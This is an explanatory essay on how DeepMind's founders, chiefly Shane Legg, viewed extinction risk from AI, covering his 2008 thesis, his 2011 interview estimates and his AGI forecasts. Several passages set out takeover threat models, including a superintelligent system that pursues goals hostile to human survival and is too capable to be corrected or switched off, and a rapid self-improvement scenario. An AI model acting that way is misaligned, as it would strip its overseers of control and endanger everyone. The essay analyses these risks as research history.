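# How DeepMind's founders viewed existential risk from AI, from 2010 to the 2023 extinction statement

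## DeepMind's three founders and the terms needed to read them

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in November 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its research groups, in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Its best-known systems are AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; and the Gemini family of language models.

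Some researchers have long argued that building AGI could end in disaster for all of humanity. They usually describe two routes. People might use a very capable system to do harm they could not manage alone, such as designing a pathogen. Or the system might pursue goals that conflict with human survival and be too capable for anyone to correct or switch off. Legg was already calling AI his top risk for the century in 2011, and he and Hassabis signed a public statement on extinction in May 2023. It is harder to establish what the three founders believed between those dates, and how strongly, because much of the evidence comes from the founders themselves or from people who did business with them.

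### The founders

Hassabis came to AI through games and neuroscience. He reached master standard at chess at 13 and programmed the simulation game *Theme Park* at 17, according to a lecture notice from the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London. He took a degree in computer science at Cambridge, founded the video game company Elixir Studios, and completed a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London. He and his colleague John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on protein structure. The prize prompted Business Insider's *Who is Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind founder who won the Nobel Prize*.

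Hassabis ran DeepMind as chief executive until August 2026. That month, he and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He would also continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery business. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, now runs the laboratory as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, without the title of chief executive.

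Legg, a New Zealander, had spent years on the theory of superintelligent machines before DeepMind existed. He finished his doctorate in 2008 at IDSIA, an AI research institute in Switzerland, with a thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*. Much of the work, supervised by Marcus Hutter, concerned AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent. At each step, the agent considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to simpler ones, discards those that its observations have ruled out, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but researchers can use it to reason precisely about what a machine with no practical limits on its intelligence would do.

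In the early 2000s Legg and the researcher Ben Goertzel also helped bring the term "artificial general intelligence" into use. Legg met Hassabis in 2009 at University College London, where Legg was a postdoctoral researcher. He is still at Google DeepMind, as its Chief AGI Scientist. In September 2026 he also became managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, a new platform for essays about AGI. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) lists its directors as Legg, Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika, and *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) names the same three as its leaders.

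Suleyman's background was in social enterprise and public policy. He left Oxford at 19, helped set up a telephone counselling service for young Muslims, worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London, and started a consultancy that applied conflict-resolution methods to social problems. At DeepMind he was chief product officer and later head of applied AI. The company put him on leave in August 2019 after staff complained about his management, and that December he announced he was moving to a policy job at Google. He co-founded another AI company, Inflection AI, in 2022, and became chief executive of Microsoft AI in March 2024.

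He still holds that post, but his duties have changed. In March 2026 Nadella and Suleyman told Microsoft's employees, in *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, that another executive would lead Copilot, the company's AI assistant, so that Suleyman could focus on building frontier models and "superintelligence". By September he was asking the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief* that he thought this would mean telling third parties how capable each company's models are.

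### AGI, superintelligence, existential risk, extinction risk

AGI has no agreed threshold. JPT's *DeepMind and Google*, a journalistic account of the two companies' struggle over control of the technology, describes it as a program that performs intellectual tasks as well as a human or better. Constantin reports that the DeepMind Institute's launch essay sets a stricter test, under which a system must show all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. A machine that lacked one of them would fail this test, however good it was at everything else. Legg told the *Financial Times* in September 2026 that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. The meaning of a founder's prediction or warning about AGI therefore depends on which definition he is using.

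Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than humans across most or all cognitive tasks. DeepMind researchers have proposed a scale that rates narrow and general systems separately. According to a summary on the blog Zbigatron, the scale places AlphaGo at the "virtuoso" level, at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and AlphaFold at the "superhuman" level, but classes both as narrow. A superintelligence would have to reach the top level as a general system, and the scale lists no general system at that level.

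An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Extinction risk is narrower, covering only the risk that all humans die. If a worldwide dictatorship used AI to make itself permanently impossible to overthrow, humanity would survive, but most of what people might have gone on to do would be lost. That would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction. A war that killed a billion people and left the rest able to rebuild would be neither extinction nor an existential catastrophe.

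Every extinction risk is an existential risk, but some existential risks, such as permanent tyranny, don't involve extinction. Someone worried mainly about tyranny could coherently put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 20% and the chance of extinction at 2%. A founder's remark about "existential" danger is therefore not necessarily about extinction, and a remark about "harm" or "misuse" may concern neither.

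### Possible, largest, probable

Three claims about AI and extinction are easy to confuse: that AI could cause human extinction, that it is the largest extinction risk, and that it will probably cause extinction.

Suppose someone in 2010 assigned these chances to the causes of human extinction over the following century. The numbers are invented.

| Cause | Chance of extinction by 2110 |
|---|---|
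| AI | 5% |
| Engineered pathogen | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1% |
| Everything else together | 1% |

This person thinks AI could cause extinction, since 5% is well above zero, and that it is the largest risk, since 5% is the highest figure in the table. But they think AI probably won't cause extinction, putting the chance that it won't at 95% and the chance that humanity survives the century at 91%.

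If the person raises the pathogen figure to 8% and leaves the AI figure unchanged, they are as worried about AI as before, but "AI is the largest risk" is now false. The claim only compares risks, so someone who thought every risk was tiny could still make it.

It is safer to infer AI's rank among extinction risks from its probability than to infer the probability from the rank. Humanity can go extinct only once, so if the chance of extinction by AI is above 50%, all other causes together must come to less than 50%, and AI is the largest risk. In a 2011 interview, Legg described AI as his number one risk for the century, which ranks it but does not by itself give a probability.

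An estimate also depends on whether the question assumes that AGI will be built. The 5% in the table might come from a 50% chance that anyone builds AGI before 2110, multiplied by a 10% chance of extinction if they do. The same person could therefore consistently answer "10%" to a question that begins "if we build AGI" and "5%" to a question about the century.

### Main events, 2008 to 2023

- **2008:** Legg completes his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*.
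- **August 2010:** Hassabis gives a talk in San Francisco on approaches to building AGI.
- **November 2010:** Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind in London.
- **June 2011:** Legg answers questions about the risks of AI for the online forum LessWrong.
- **January 2014:** Google buys DeepMind and reportedly agrees to set up an ethics and safety board.
- **2015:** DeepMind opens talks with Google on becoming a semi-independent company, under the code name Project Mario.
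- **2019:** A press report describes the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract said to govern control of any AGI that DeepMind built.
- **December 2019:** Suleyman announces that he is leaving DeepMind for Google.
- **2021:** The talks on semi-independence end without a deal.
- **April 2023:** Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain.
- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, publishes the Statement on AI Risk, with Hassabis and Legg among its signers.

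### What each kind of evidence is worth

Nobody can observe a belief directly, so we have to infer it from what a person writes, says and does. These are evidence of a belief only to the extent that someone without it would have been less likely to write, say or do the same things. In probability theory, the odds that someone holds a belief after new evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of how likely the evidence was if they hold the belief to how likely it was if they don't.

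An observer might start with a 50% estimate that the head of an AI laboratory seriously fears extinction. If 90% of worried laboratory heads would tell an interviewer that safety matters, and 80% of unworried ones would too, the ratio is 90/80, or about 1.1, and hearing the remark should raise the estimate to only 53%. If 30% of the worried would give up a large sum of money to secure outside oversight, against 5% of the unworried, the ratio is 6, and seeing the sacrifice should raise the estimate from 50% to about 86%. Not seeing it should lower the estimate much less, to about 42%, since most worried people wouldn't make it either. The percentages are made up, but the sacrifice really is stronger evidence than its absence, which is a reason for caution about inferring disbelief from what the founders didn't do.

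A text written at the time is the best guide to what its author was then prepared to say, because later events cannot have influenced it. But the readers of LessWrong in 2011 took AI risk more seriously than almost anyone else did, and a writer may adjust what they say to suit such readers. The text also records only one person's views on one day, so Legg's answers are not evidence of what Suleyman thought.

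Recollections are weaker evidence, even when they are honest. People tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, and a founder who explains in the 2020s why he started a company in 2010 knows what has happened since. A recollection is more credible when a document from the period agrees with it, or when it embarrasses the person telling it. Agreement between two colleagues' recollections adds little if they have heard each other tell the story for ten years, because their accounts are no longer independent.

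A leaked contract term is useful evidence because the parties wrote it for each other and not for the public. But the source of a leak chooses what to pass on, and a reporter may have heard the clause described without seeing its wording. The term can also be good evidence that the founders wanted oversight but poor evidence of which danger they had in mind. Founders might ask for an outside board with power over AGI because they feared extinction, because they feared military use, or simply because they wanted to keep the parent company at a distance.

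An action that required real sacrifice can be the strongest evidence of what a founder believed about risk, provided that no other motive explains it equally well. That condition often fails, as it does for the founding of DeepMind. People who thought AGI harmless would have had good reason to build it, but so would people who thought it dangerous, expected somebody to build it anyway, and trusted themselves more than their rivals. The founding is therefore weak evidence for either belief. Suleyman's departure in 2019 is also weak evidence about his view of risk, given the complaints that preceded it.

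Public statements are hard to interpret because the speaker has several audiences at once, among them regulators, recruits, investors and the speaker's own employer. The speaker's incentives can also conflict, since talk of danger may invite regulation but may also advertise how powerful the product is. Even an official explanation can leave someone's motives unclear, as it did when Hassabis changed jobs in 2026. He told staff he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". Three engineers who spoke anonymously to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, saw a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California, which a Google spokesperson denied. Both accounts could be partly true. The engineers had no more access to Hassabis's private reasons than any other colleague, and his message was a company announcement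 as well as an explanation.

A signed statement has a fixed wording and date, so the signer can't be misquoted. But the signer usually didn't write it, and whoever did had reason to choose wording that many people could accept. Signers may therefore disagree widely about how likely the risk is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% can both sincerely sign a call to reduce it.

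## Shane Legg's written views on extinction risk, 2008 to 2011

Legg was writing about the dangers of superintelligent machines more than two years before he co-founded DeepMind. In his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) left the subject to the last section of the main text, "Is building intelligent machines a good idea?", which is under three pages long. Much of the thesis drew on papers he had written with his supervisor, Hutter, but Legg noted in the preface that the closing chapter was his own and previously unpublished, so it is good evidence of his personal view.

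Legg began by arguing that superintelligence is physically possible. A human brain runs on about 25 watts, whereas a large supercomputer of the time could draw 10 megawatts, and a wire on a microchip carried signals about 4 million times as fast as a nerve fibre. He then described several ways to build an intelligent machine, including a scaled-down AIXI, a simulated brain and artificial evolution. He couldn't say how likely any of them was to work, but he thought it was not obvious that all of them would fail. Because success would change so much, he thought even a small chance of it in the foreseeable future was enough reason to prepare.

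To explain how large the change might be, Legg quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better successor, which could do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Legg added that humans dominate the Earth through intelligence rather than size, strength or speed, so it was hard to imagine what would follow if something more intelligent appeared. He wrote that it might bring great wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". He did not estimate the probability of the nightmare scenario, mention extinction, or explain why a machine would harm anyone.

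Legg was firmer about timing, and wanted serious work to start at once. He argued that technology tends to advance in leaps while ethical thinking catches up slowly, and that people had debated even racial and gender equality for centuries. He thought that if researchers waited until intelligent machines seemed close, they would have too little time to think the problem through.

The thesis ends with Lord Acton's remark that absolute power corrupts absolutely. Legg thought this perhaps too pessimistic, because power is neither good nor evil in itself and only "amplifies intention". If anything ever approached absolute power, he wrote, a superintelligent machine would come close. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for general readers written about two years after Google bought DeepMind, quotes the words "something approaching absolute power" alongside "the number one risk for this century",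 as if Legg had used both in interviews to describe what he expected. The first phrase comes from a conditional sentence in the thesis, and Legg immediately added that careful preparation might bring an age of unmatched prosperity.

### The interview of June 2011

Legg first gave numerical estimates of extinction risk in an email interview with Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong contributor who was writing to AI researchers to find out how seriously they took the risk. Kruel posted the answers on 17 June 2011, seven months after DeepMind's founding. He introduced Legg as a theorist who had worked on AIXI and didn't mention the company.

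Legg answered Kruel's questions by email, so we have his exact words, and he had time to choose them. This makes the interview reliable evidence of what he was willing to say in public, but a much less reliable measure of what he believed. Kruel's post includes no follow-up questions, so nobody pressed Legg to clarify an ambiguous answer, and Legg showed no calculation behind his figures. We can't tell from a few lines written for a forum how long he had thought about a number, or whether he would have given the same one a month later.

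Kruel asked whether the risks from AI outweighed other existential risks. Legg answered, "It's my number 1 risk for this century," and ranked an engineered pathogen a close second, though he admitted to knowing little about pathogens. As the co-founder of a company trying to build AGI, he had no obvious commercial reason to say this, which makes it more credible. But Kruel had defined the question as which risk would do most damage to Legg's long-term goals if nobody did anything to reduce it. Someone could rank AI first on those terms and still expect people to deal with the danger in time.

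Kruel also asked for the probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done AI", and Legg's reply contains the interview's best-known figures. Legg said the answer depended on definitions. He thought humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but he considered extinction at some point in the next million years very different from extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. About the one-year version he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

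The figures assume that somebody has built roughly human-level AI, and they cover only about a year after that. Legg also gave them in reply to a question about badly made AI. He didn't repeat that condition and may have been thinking of AI in general, but the wording of the question is the best guide to what he meant.

Quoting the range as a flat "5% to 50% chance of doom" leaves out all of this. To work out the overall chance of extinction from AI, a reader would also need to know how likely people are to build human-level AI, how likely they are to do it badly, the risk if they do it well, and the risk after the first year. Legg gave only part of the first of these. He thought human-level AI was 10% likely by 2018, 50% likely by 2028 and 90% likely by 2050, if no catastrophe halted progress.

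If there is a 90% chance that someone builds human-level AI and a 30% chance (an invented figure) that they do it badly, the chance that badly done AI causes extinction in its first year is between about 1% (0.9 × 0.3 × 5%) and about 14% (0.9 × 0.3 × 50%). Including slower extinctions, and extinctions caused by carefully built AI, would raise the total. The flat version could therefore be too high or too low, and the interview doesn't contain enough information to tell which.

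Legg named 5% and 50%, figures a factor of ten apart, to show how little he knew. It would be a mistake to treat them as the ends of a confidence interval, or to take their midpoint, 27.5%, as his estimate.

Legg sounded gloomier in some earlier comments on the blog posts of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit concerned with the safety of advanced AI. He wrote that if somebody was going to set off a superintelligent machine, he would prefer "a machine that will only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would because its makers had never considered safety. The comments are undated on the page that collects them, but they probably predate DeepMind, because in others on the same page Legg mentions his thesis and his work on models of cognitive bias in finance, the field of his postdoctoral fellowship.

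Taken literally, this puts the danger from careless AI close to certainty, well above anything he told Kruel. But I would not read the difference as a sign that he had become more optimistic by 2011.

Legg was arguing with people who already expected an unsafe superintelligence to kill everyone, and he may have granted their premise to show that some safety was better than none. He also set no time limit, whereas the 2011 figures cover a single year.

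Kruel also asked about suffering, and Legg thought prolonged suffering "quite unlikely". He wrote that a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it efficiently, and that he didn't expect anyone to design a machine to maximise suffering. Neither reason applies to a machine that keeps people alive for its own purposes. One LessWrong reader thought this likely, because a superintelligence would value humans as evidence about its own history and about alien species it might one day meet. The same reader expected humans to dwindle to a tiny fraction of one per cent of "the ecosystem". If that reader is right, extinction is less likely than Legg feared, but the outcome could still be an existential catastrophe.

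### Can safety research come before AGI?

Kruel also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before they tried to build AGI. Legg saw "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". Researchers did not agree on what intelligence is or how to measure it, he said, let alone on how a human-level AI would work. He didn't see how they could make something safe without knowing what it was. He thought some theoretical problems were worth tackling early, but he expected abstract analysis to be very shaky until people had a concrete understanding of AGI.

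This seems to conflict with his thesis, in which he had called for serious work to begin immediately. The two positions are compatible if he thought people could usefully debate the ethics and social effects of AGI before they could prove anything about its behaviour.

A LessWrong reader objected that trying to understand AGI is different from trying to build it. Researchers could study a space of possible designs, verify that every design in it was safe, and only then explore it. Computer scientists already do something similar on a small scale when they prove that every program in certain restricted languages will eventually halt, including programs that nobody has written yet.

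The reader was right that understanding and building are different activities. In his doctoral work, Legg had himself proved theorems with Hutter about AIXI, an agent that nobody can build, and he mentioned a doctoral student, Nick Hay, who was studying whether the theory could help with safety. But Legg also cited Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide whether two algorithms compute the same function. For the same reason, no general procedure can check every possible program for safe behaviour. Researchers can get round this by restricting the designs they consider, but they then need to know that the remaining designs include an AGI, which is hard without the understanding that Legg thought was missing. The reader did not show that researchers could gain enough understanding while putting off building.

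Legg had a second argument, which he left out of the interview. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) set the goal of building an AI whose makers could guarantee, by more than testing, that its values would survive a billion rounds of self-modification. Legg replied in the comments that a small group with this goal would be solving a harder problem than its competitors, with fewer methods, and would probably not finish first. Its provably safe design could not help people whom another group's AI had already killed. He wanted to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", since that was likely to be the one that mattered.

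This is a better answer to the LessWrong reader than the chicken-and-egg argument, because even if a team can verify a space of designs before building anything, the work takes time, and less careful teams will not wait.

In a 2009 blog post, Legg proposed an alternative to proving safety first. A parent organisation would act like a venture capital firm for AGI, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress. Meanwhile, it would develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team started to make serious progress, the organisation would focus on making that team's design as safe as possible. Legg's doubts about proving safety first were convenient for the co-founder of an AGI company, but he clearly didn't invent them to defend one, since he held them before DeepMind existed.

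The plan depends on being able to make a design safe when it is already well advanced. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), held after the Singularity Institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching an arbitrary AGI project on the brink of disaster and giving it results that would make its AI safe. He said the developers would need to have worked with far more concern from the ground up. If he was right, Legg's parent organisation might find that its leading team had a design it ought to abandon, just as rivals were catching up.

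Other AGI researchers doubted that the Institute had made its case. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, complained that he had found no clear logical argument for the Institute's view that an AGI without a provably friendly design would probably lead to disaster. Legg shared much of the Institute's alarm but thought its plan would fail.

### Who would scale the machine up

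Kruel asked how likely a human-level AI was to modify itself into something massively superhuman within hours, days or five years. Legg gave no probability. He called "human level" a vague term, because any such machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. He suspected that the people who understood the machine would be the ones to scale it up to something significantly superhuman, and that the machine would be likely to improve itself only after that. He wrote that this self-improvement "could be very fast, could be impossible", and that even theoretically optimal algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from each increase in computing power.

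Yudkowsky expected the machine to take over earlier. In his account, an AI reaches a point where it can keep improving itself, probably before it could write its own textbook on AI theory, and its abilities then rise quickly to near the limits of its hardware. He thought his argument would hold even if this rise took two years.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post framed the disagreement in terms of a number, *k*, as in a nuclear chain reaction. In a simple version, each improvement lets the machine find *k* further improvements of the same size. If *k* is 0.5, one improvement by a human leads to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 in total. If *k* is 0.9, the total is 10. If *k* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something else, such as the hardware, stops it. The reader suspected that AI might spend decades with *k* below 1, with people still important to its progress. Legg's answer is consistent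 with this view, though he gave no timescale.

Legg had already described a case in which having people do the scaling was not reassuring, even though people can stop and run tests. On 31 October 2009 he gave a two-hour talk at Birkbeck College in London, which The Lecture List advertised to the public. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reported that the last of the 43 slides described a "Halloween Scenario". Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform a quadrillion operations a second, researchers would have powerful algorithms that explained and replicated deep belief networks (a kind of layered neural network), and they would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

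Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI. Some would get promising results, which would earn them access to supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as their desktops, but no one would have a practical theory of how to make such a system friendly. As Wood explained it, superintelligence might appear suddenly when researchers moved an almost human-level program to the larger machine, with unpredictable results. People control every step in this scenario, and the danger is that they don't know what the program will do on the larger machine.

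### Late alarm and an arms race

Legg told Kruel that reducing the risks from AI needed "much more" money than it was getting, but that money alone was unlikely to help much and might make things worse. He thought the main obstacle was cultural, and that the study of these risks would remain a fringe subject until people took seriously the idea of human-level AI within their lifetimes.

Legg therefore thought awareness of the risk was too low, but he also worried that by the time mainstream researchers became concerned, large companies or governments might "start to secretly panic" and set off an arms race.

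He didn't explain the mechanism, but it is easy to reconstruct. A government convinced by evidence that AGI is near will also believe that its rivals may be close. Each government then has a reason to hurry, even if all of them would be safer going slowly. A reader of Yudkowsky's post described the same problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side puts off questions of friendliness to finish first.

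A race could also start without alarm, because companies that had never thought about extinction could compete for profit. And alarm doesn't always lead to a race. A government that fears losing to a rival will speed up, but one that fears extinction has a reason to negotiate limits, provided it can check that others are keeping to them. Secret panic is dangerous partly because it makes such checks harder. Neither point contradicts Legg, who said only that an arms race was a risk.

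Taken together, Legg's arguments imply that there will be very little time for safety work. Most of it has to wait until researchers have concrete designs for AGI, but those designs are likely to alarm people and make everyone hurry. One way to gain time would be for people to take the risk seriously earlier, while AGI still looked distant. Another, which follows from his 2009 blog post, would be for people who cared about safety to fund or run the team that built AGI first.

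## Legg's forecast of human-level AI around 2028

Years before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg was already predicting human-level AI around 2028, and his estimate has barely changed since. The date indicates how much time he thought safety researchers had. His confidence in it is less clear, because two statements he made six months apart in 2011 imply very different amounts of uncertainty.

### The 2009 version and its reasoning

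Legg (2009) published the earliest known version of this forecast with a range of dates in his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* on 7 December 2009, eleven months before DeepMind's founding. He wrote that for the past ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. After trying to quantify his beliefs more systematically, he still thought 2025 was the single most likely year, but his mean estimate was 2028 because of the probability he gave to the 2030s. He thought AGI was 90% likely to arrive between 2018 and 2036. He also predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived when it did.

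Legg started from computing power, plotting the speed of the fastest supercomputers over 50 years. He expected the trend to reach about 10^18 arithmetic operations a second by 2020, and 10^20 before 2030 even if growth slowed a little. He concluded that a lack of computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Faster machines would also speed up that search and make less efficient algorithms usable.

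Legg's hardware forecast was slightly early. Japan's Fugaku, the world's fastest supercomputer at the end of 2020, ran at a little under half of 10^18 operations a second on the standard benchmark. The American machine Frontier passed 10^18 in 2022.

Legg looked to neuroscience for the algorithms. He thought the brain was "a fairly sensible looking AGI design", and leading experts had told him they already had a good idea of how it learns from reward. He thought the cortex would be much harder to understand, and he didn't expect neuroscientists to help AGI designers much with it for at least five years. But he guessed that within ten years machine-learning researchers would have layered models powerful enough to do the cortex's job in an AGI. This was broadly right, since engineers built today's large neural networks without first explaining the cortex, though several of the methods he listed,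 such as slow feature analysis, played little part.

In the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, objected that Legg's range was too narrow. He argued that if people with similar knowledge disagreed with Legg, Legg needed a good explanation of why before he could be 90% confident in an 18-year window. Legg replied that few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and the growth of computing power, and that the ones he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted they were probably a biased sample.

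Shulman's objection was a good one. A survey of 26 contributors to a volume on emerging technologies, backed by the US National Science Foundation, had given a median date of 2085 for AI equivalent to the human brain. People with an unusual interest in AGI may make the same mistakes about it, so their agreement added little to Legg's case.

Shulman also pointed out that Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, disagreed very strongly with the estimates. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered, before explaining why he doubted cognitive science would help to build AGI. Legg said this in passing, but he would have had little reason to hope for a delay if he had expected AGI to be safe.

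### Two forecasts from 2011

In June 2011 Legg told Kruel that human-level AI was 10% likely by 2018, 50% likely by 2028 and 90% likely by 2050. On 31 December he wrote on his blog that he had decided "once again" to leave his prediction unchanged. It was a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. Both forecasts assumed that no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, would interrupt progress.

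A waiting time has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The wait can't be negative but can be very long, so the curve has a long tail on the right. Two numbers determine its shape: μ, the mean of the logarithm, and σ, the logarithm's standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the forecaster is. In terms of these:

- mode = e^(μ − σ²)
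- median = e^μ
- mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Legg didn't say when the wait began. If it began at the start of 2012, the day after his post, and each date refers to the start of the year, then the mode is 13 years and the mean is 16. Dividing the mean by the mode eliminates μ:

16/13 = e^(3σ²/2), so σ² = ⅔ × ln(16/13) ≈ 0.138, and σ ≈ 0.37.

The median is 13 × e^0.138, or about 14.9 years, which falls at the end of 2026. Dividing the median by e^(1.28σ), which is about 1.61, gives a 10% point of 9.3 years, or 2021. Multiplying by the same factor gives a 90% point of 24 years, or 2036.

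The June answers also fit a log-normal distribution quite well. In a log-normal distribution, the median is the square root of the product of the 10% and 90% points. Legg's 10% and 90% points are 6.5 and 38.5 years from mid-2011, which implies a median of 15.8 years, close to his stated median of 16.5. But the spread is much wider, with σ = ln(38.5/6.5) ÷ 2.56 ≈ 0.69.

| | June 2011 | 31 December 2011 |
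|---|---|---|
| σ | about 0.69 | about 0.37 |
| Mode | about 2022 | 2025 (stated) |
| Median | 2028 (stated) | about 2027 |
| Mean | about 2032 | 2028 (stated) |
| 10% to 90% range | 2018 to 2050 (stated) | about 2021 to 2036 |
| Chance of arrival before 2018 | 10% (stated) | under 1% |
| Chance of arrival after 2050 | 10% (stated) | under 1% |

The two forecasts have almost the same median, but in June Legg gave a 20% chance to dates that have almost no probability under the December curve.

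The assumptions behind the calculation can't explain the gap. Counting from the start of 2010 instead of 2012 lowers σ only to 0.35 and doesn't change the median. If Legg rounded the mode and mean to the nearest year, σ could be between about 0.30 and 0.43. A σ of 0.7 with a mode of 2025 would require a mean of about 2039.

Legg also does not seem to have changed his mind between June and December. He had described the same log-normal distribution in 2010 and said he had settled on its parameters the year before. His 2009 range supports this, because for a log-normal with his mode and mean, with years counted from the start of 2010, the shortest interval containing 90% of the probability runs from about 2018 to 2037, almost exactly the range he gave.

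Legg probably never compared the two forecasts. The narrower curve is better evidence of his considered view, since he worked it out deliberately and repeated it for years, whereas the June figures were three numbers in an email. The June figures may still have been the better forecast, because they allowed more for the possibility, which Shulman had raised, that Legg was wrong about how AGI would come about.

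### The "proto-AGI" prediction

In the December 2011 post, Legg also said he expected to see an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019. It would have basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, all essentially learned rather than programmed, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

When the deadline came, a LessWrong reader asked how close researchers were. Another replied that rudimentary learned versions of each ability existed, but nobody seemed to have tried to combine them in one system. In 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single neural network that could play video games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and control a robot arm. A third reader thought Gato seemed to qualify, and that a team that really tried could have built something good enough in 2019.

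The prediction was still wrong. Legg said he expected to see such a system, not just that somebody could have built one. Gato was more than two years late and, because it did not process sound, did not fully match his description. It also learned mainly by imitating recorded examples, so its ability to solve new problems is debatable. But Legg was right about the direction of research. In 2011 it was far from obvious that one network would learn to see, talk and move, and an error of two or three years is small for an eight-year forecast of this kind.

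### The same number in 2023, 2025 and 2026

In October 2023, Legg repeated the forecast in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. He gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and said he wouldn't be surprised if it took longer.

Legg gave the same odds in Google DeepMind's December 2025 podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, but this time for what he called "minimal AGI". He told the host, Hannah Fry, that the prediction was on his blog from 2009. The post does give 2028, but as the mean, and the 50% figure comes from his answer to Kruel.

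In September 2026 Legg told the *Financial Times* that he still saw a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面*, 2026).

It is tempting to admire the consistency, as Fry did. But a forecaster who keeps saying "50% by 2028" while the years pass without AGI is not standing still. Each year without it uses up some of the original probability, so on the old curve the chance of arrival in the time remaining falls. If F is the probability that AGI has arrived by a given date, the updated chance is:

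(F(end of 2028) − F(now)) ÷ (1 − F(now))

Legg's joke about 2029 suggests that "by 2028" means by the end of that year. The last column applies the formula to the December 2011 curve and assumes, as he did, that AGI had not yet arrived.

| Date | Legg's figure | Updated chance on the December 2011 curve |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 50% | about 51% |
| December 2025 | 50% | about 36% |
| September 2026 | 50% | about 30% |

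Legg's 2023 forecast almost exactly matched what his old curve implied. By 2026 he expected noticeably faster progress than the curve did, and the gap is wider compared with his June 2011 figures, which give about 15%. Either he had learned something since 2023 that made him expect faster progress, or he was repeating the 50% out of habit, or he was now forecasting something easier to achieve.

Faster progress is a plausible explanation. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had mostly underestimated progress. The main exception was the leaders of AI companies, who were only slightly too optimistic.

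Legg's account of the forecast's origin has also changed. He told Patel that he formed the belief around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, though in 2009 and 2010 he had traced it to about 1999. In the later account, he expected computing power and data to grow exponentially, which would make scalable algorithms more valuable and encourage people to find them. In the 2020s, models would then train on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, which he expected would make AGI possible. The 2009 post contains the argument about computing power but not the one about data. Legg may well have believed both at the time, but the data argument matches what happened with language models so closely that he may have refined it in hindsight.

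### Is "minimal AGI" the same as "human-level AI"?

Legg said on Google DeepMind's podcast that a minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. He rejected a higher bar because many people would fail it, and he regards people as generally intelligent. "Full AGI" would cover everything human minds can achieve, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

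Legg proposed testing for minimal AGI in two stages. The system would first attempt thousands of tasks for which typical human performance is known, and a single failure would rule it out. If it passed, a team with access to its inner workings would spend a month or two looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. If they found none, he would accept it as AGI for most practical purposes.

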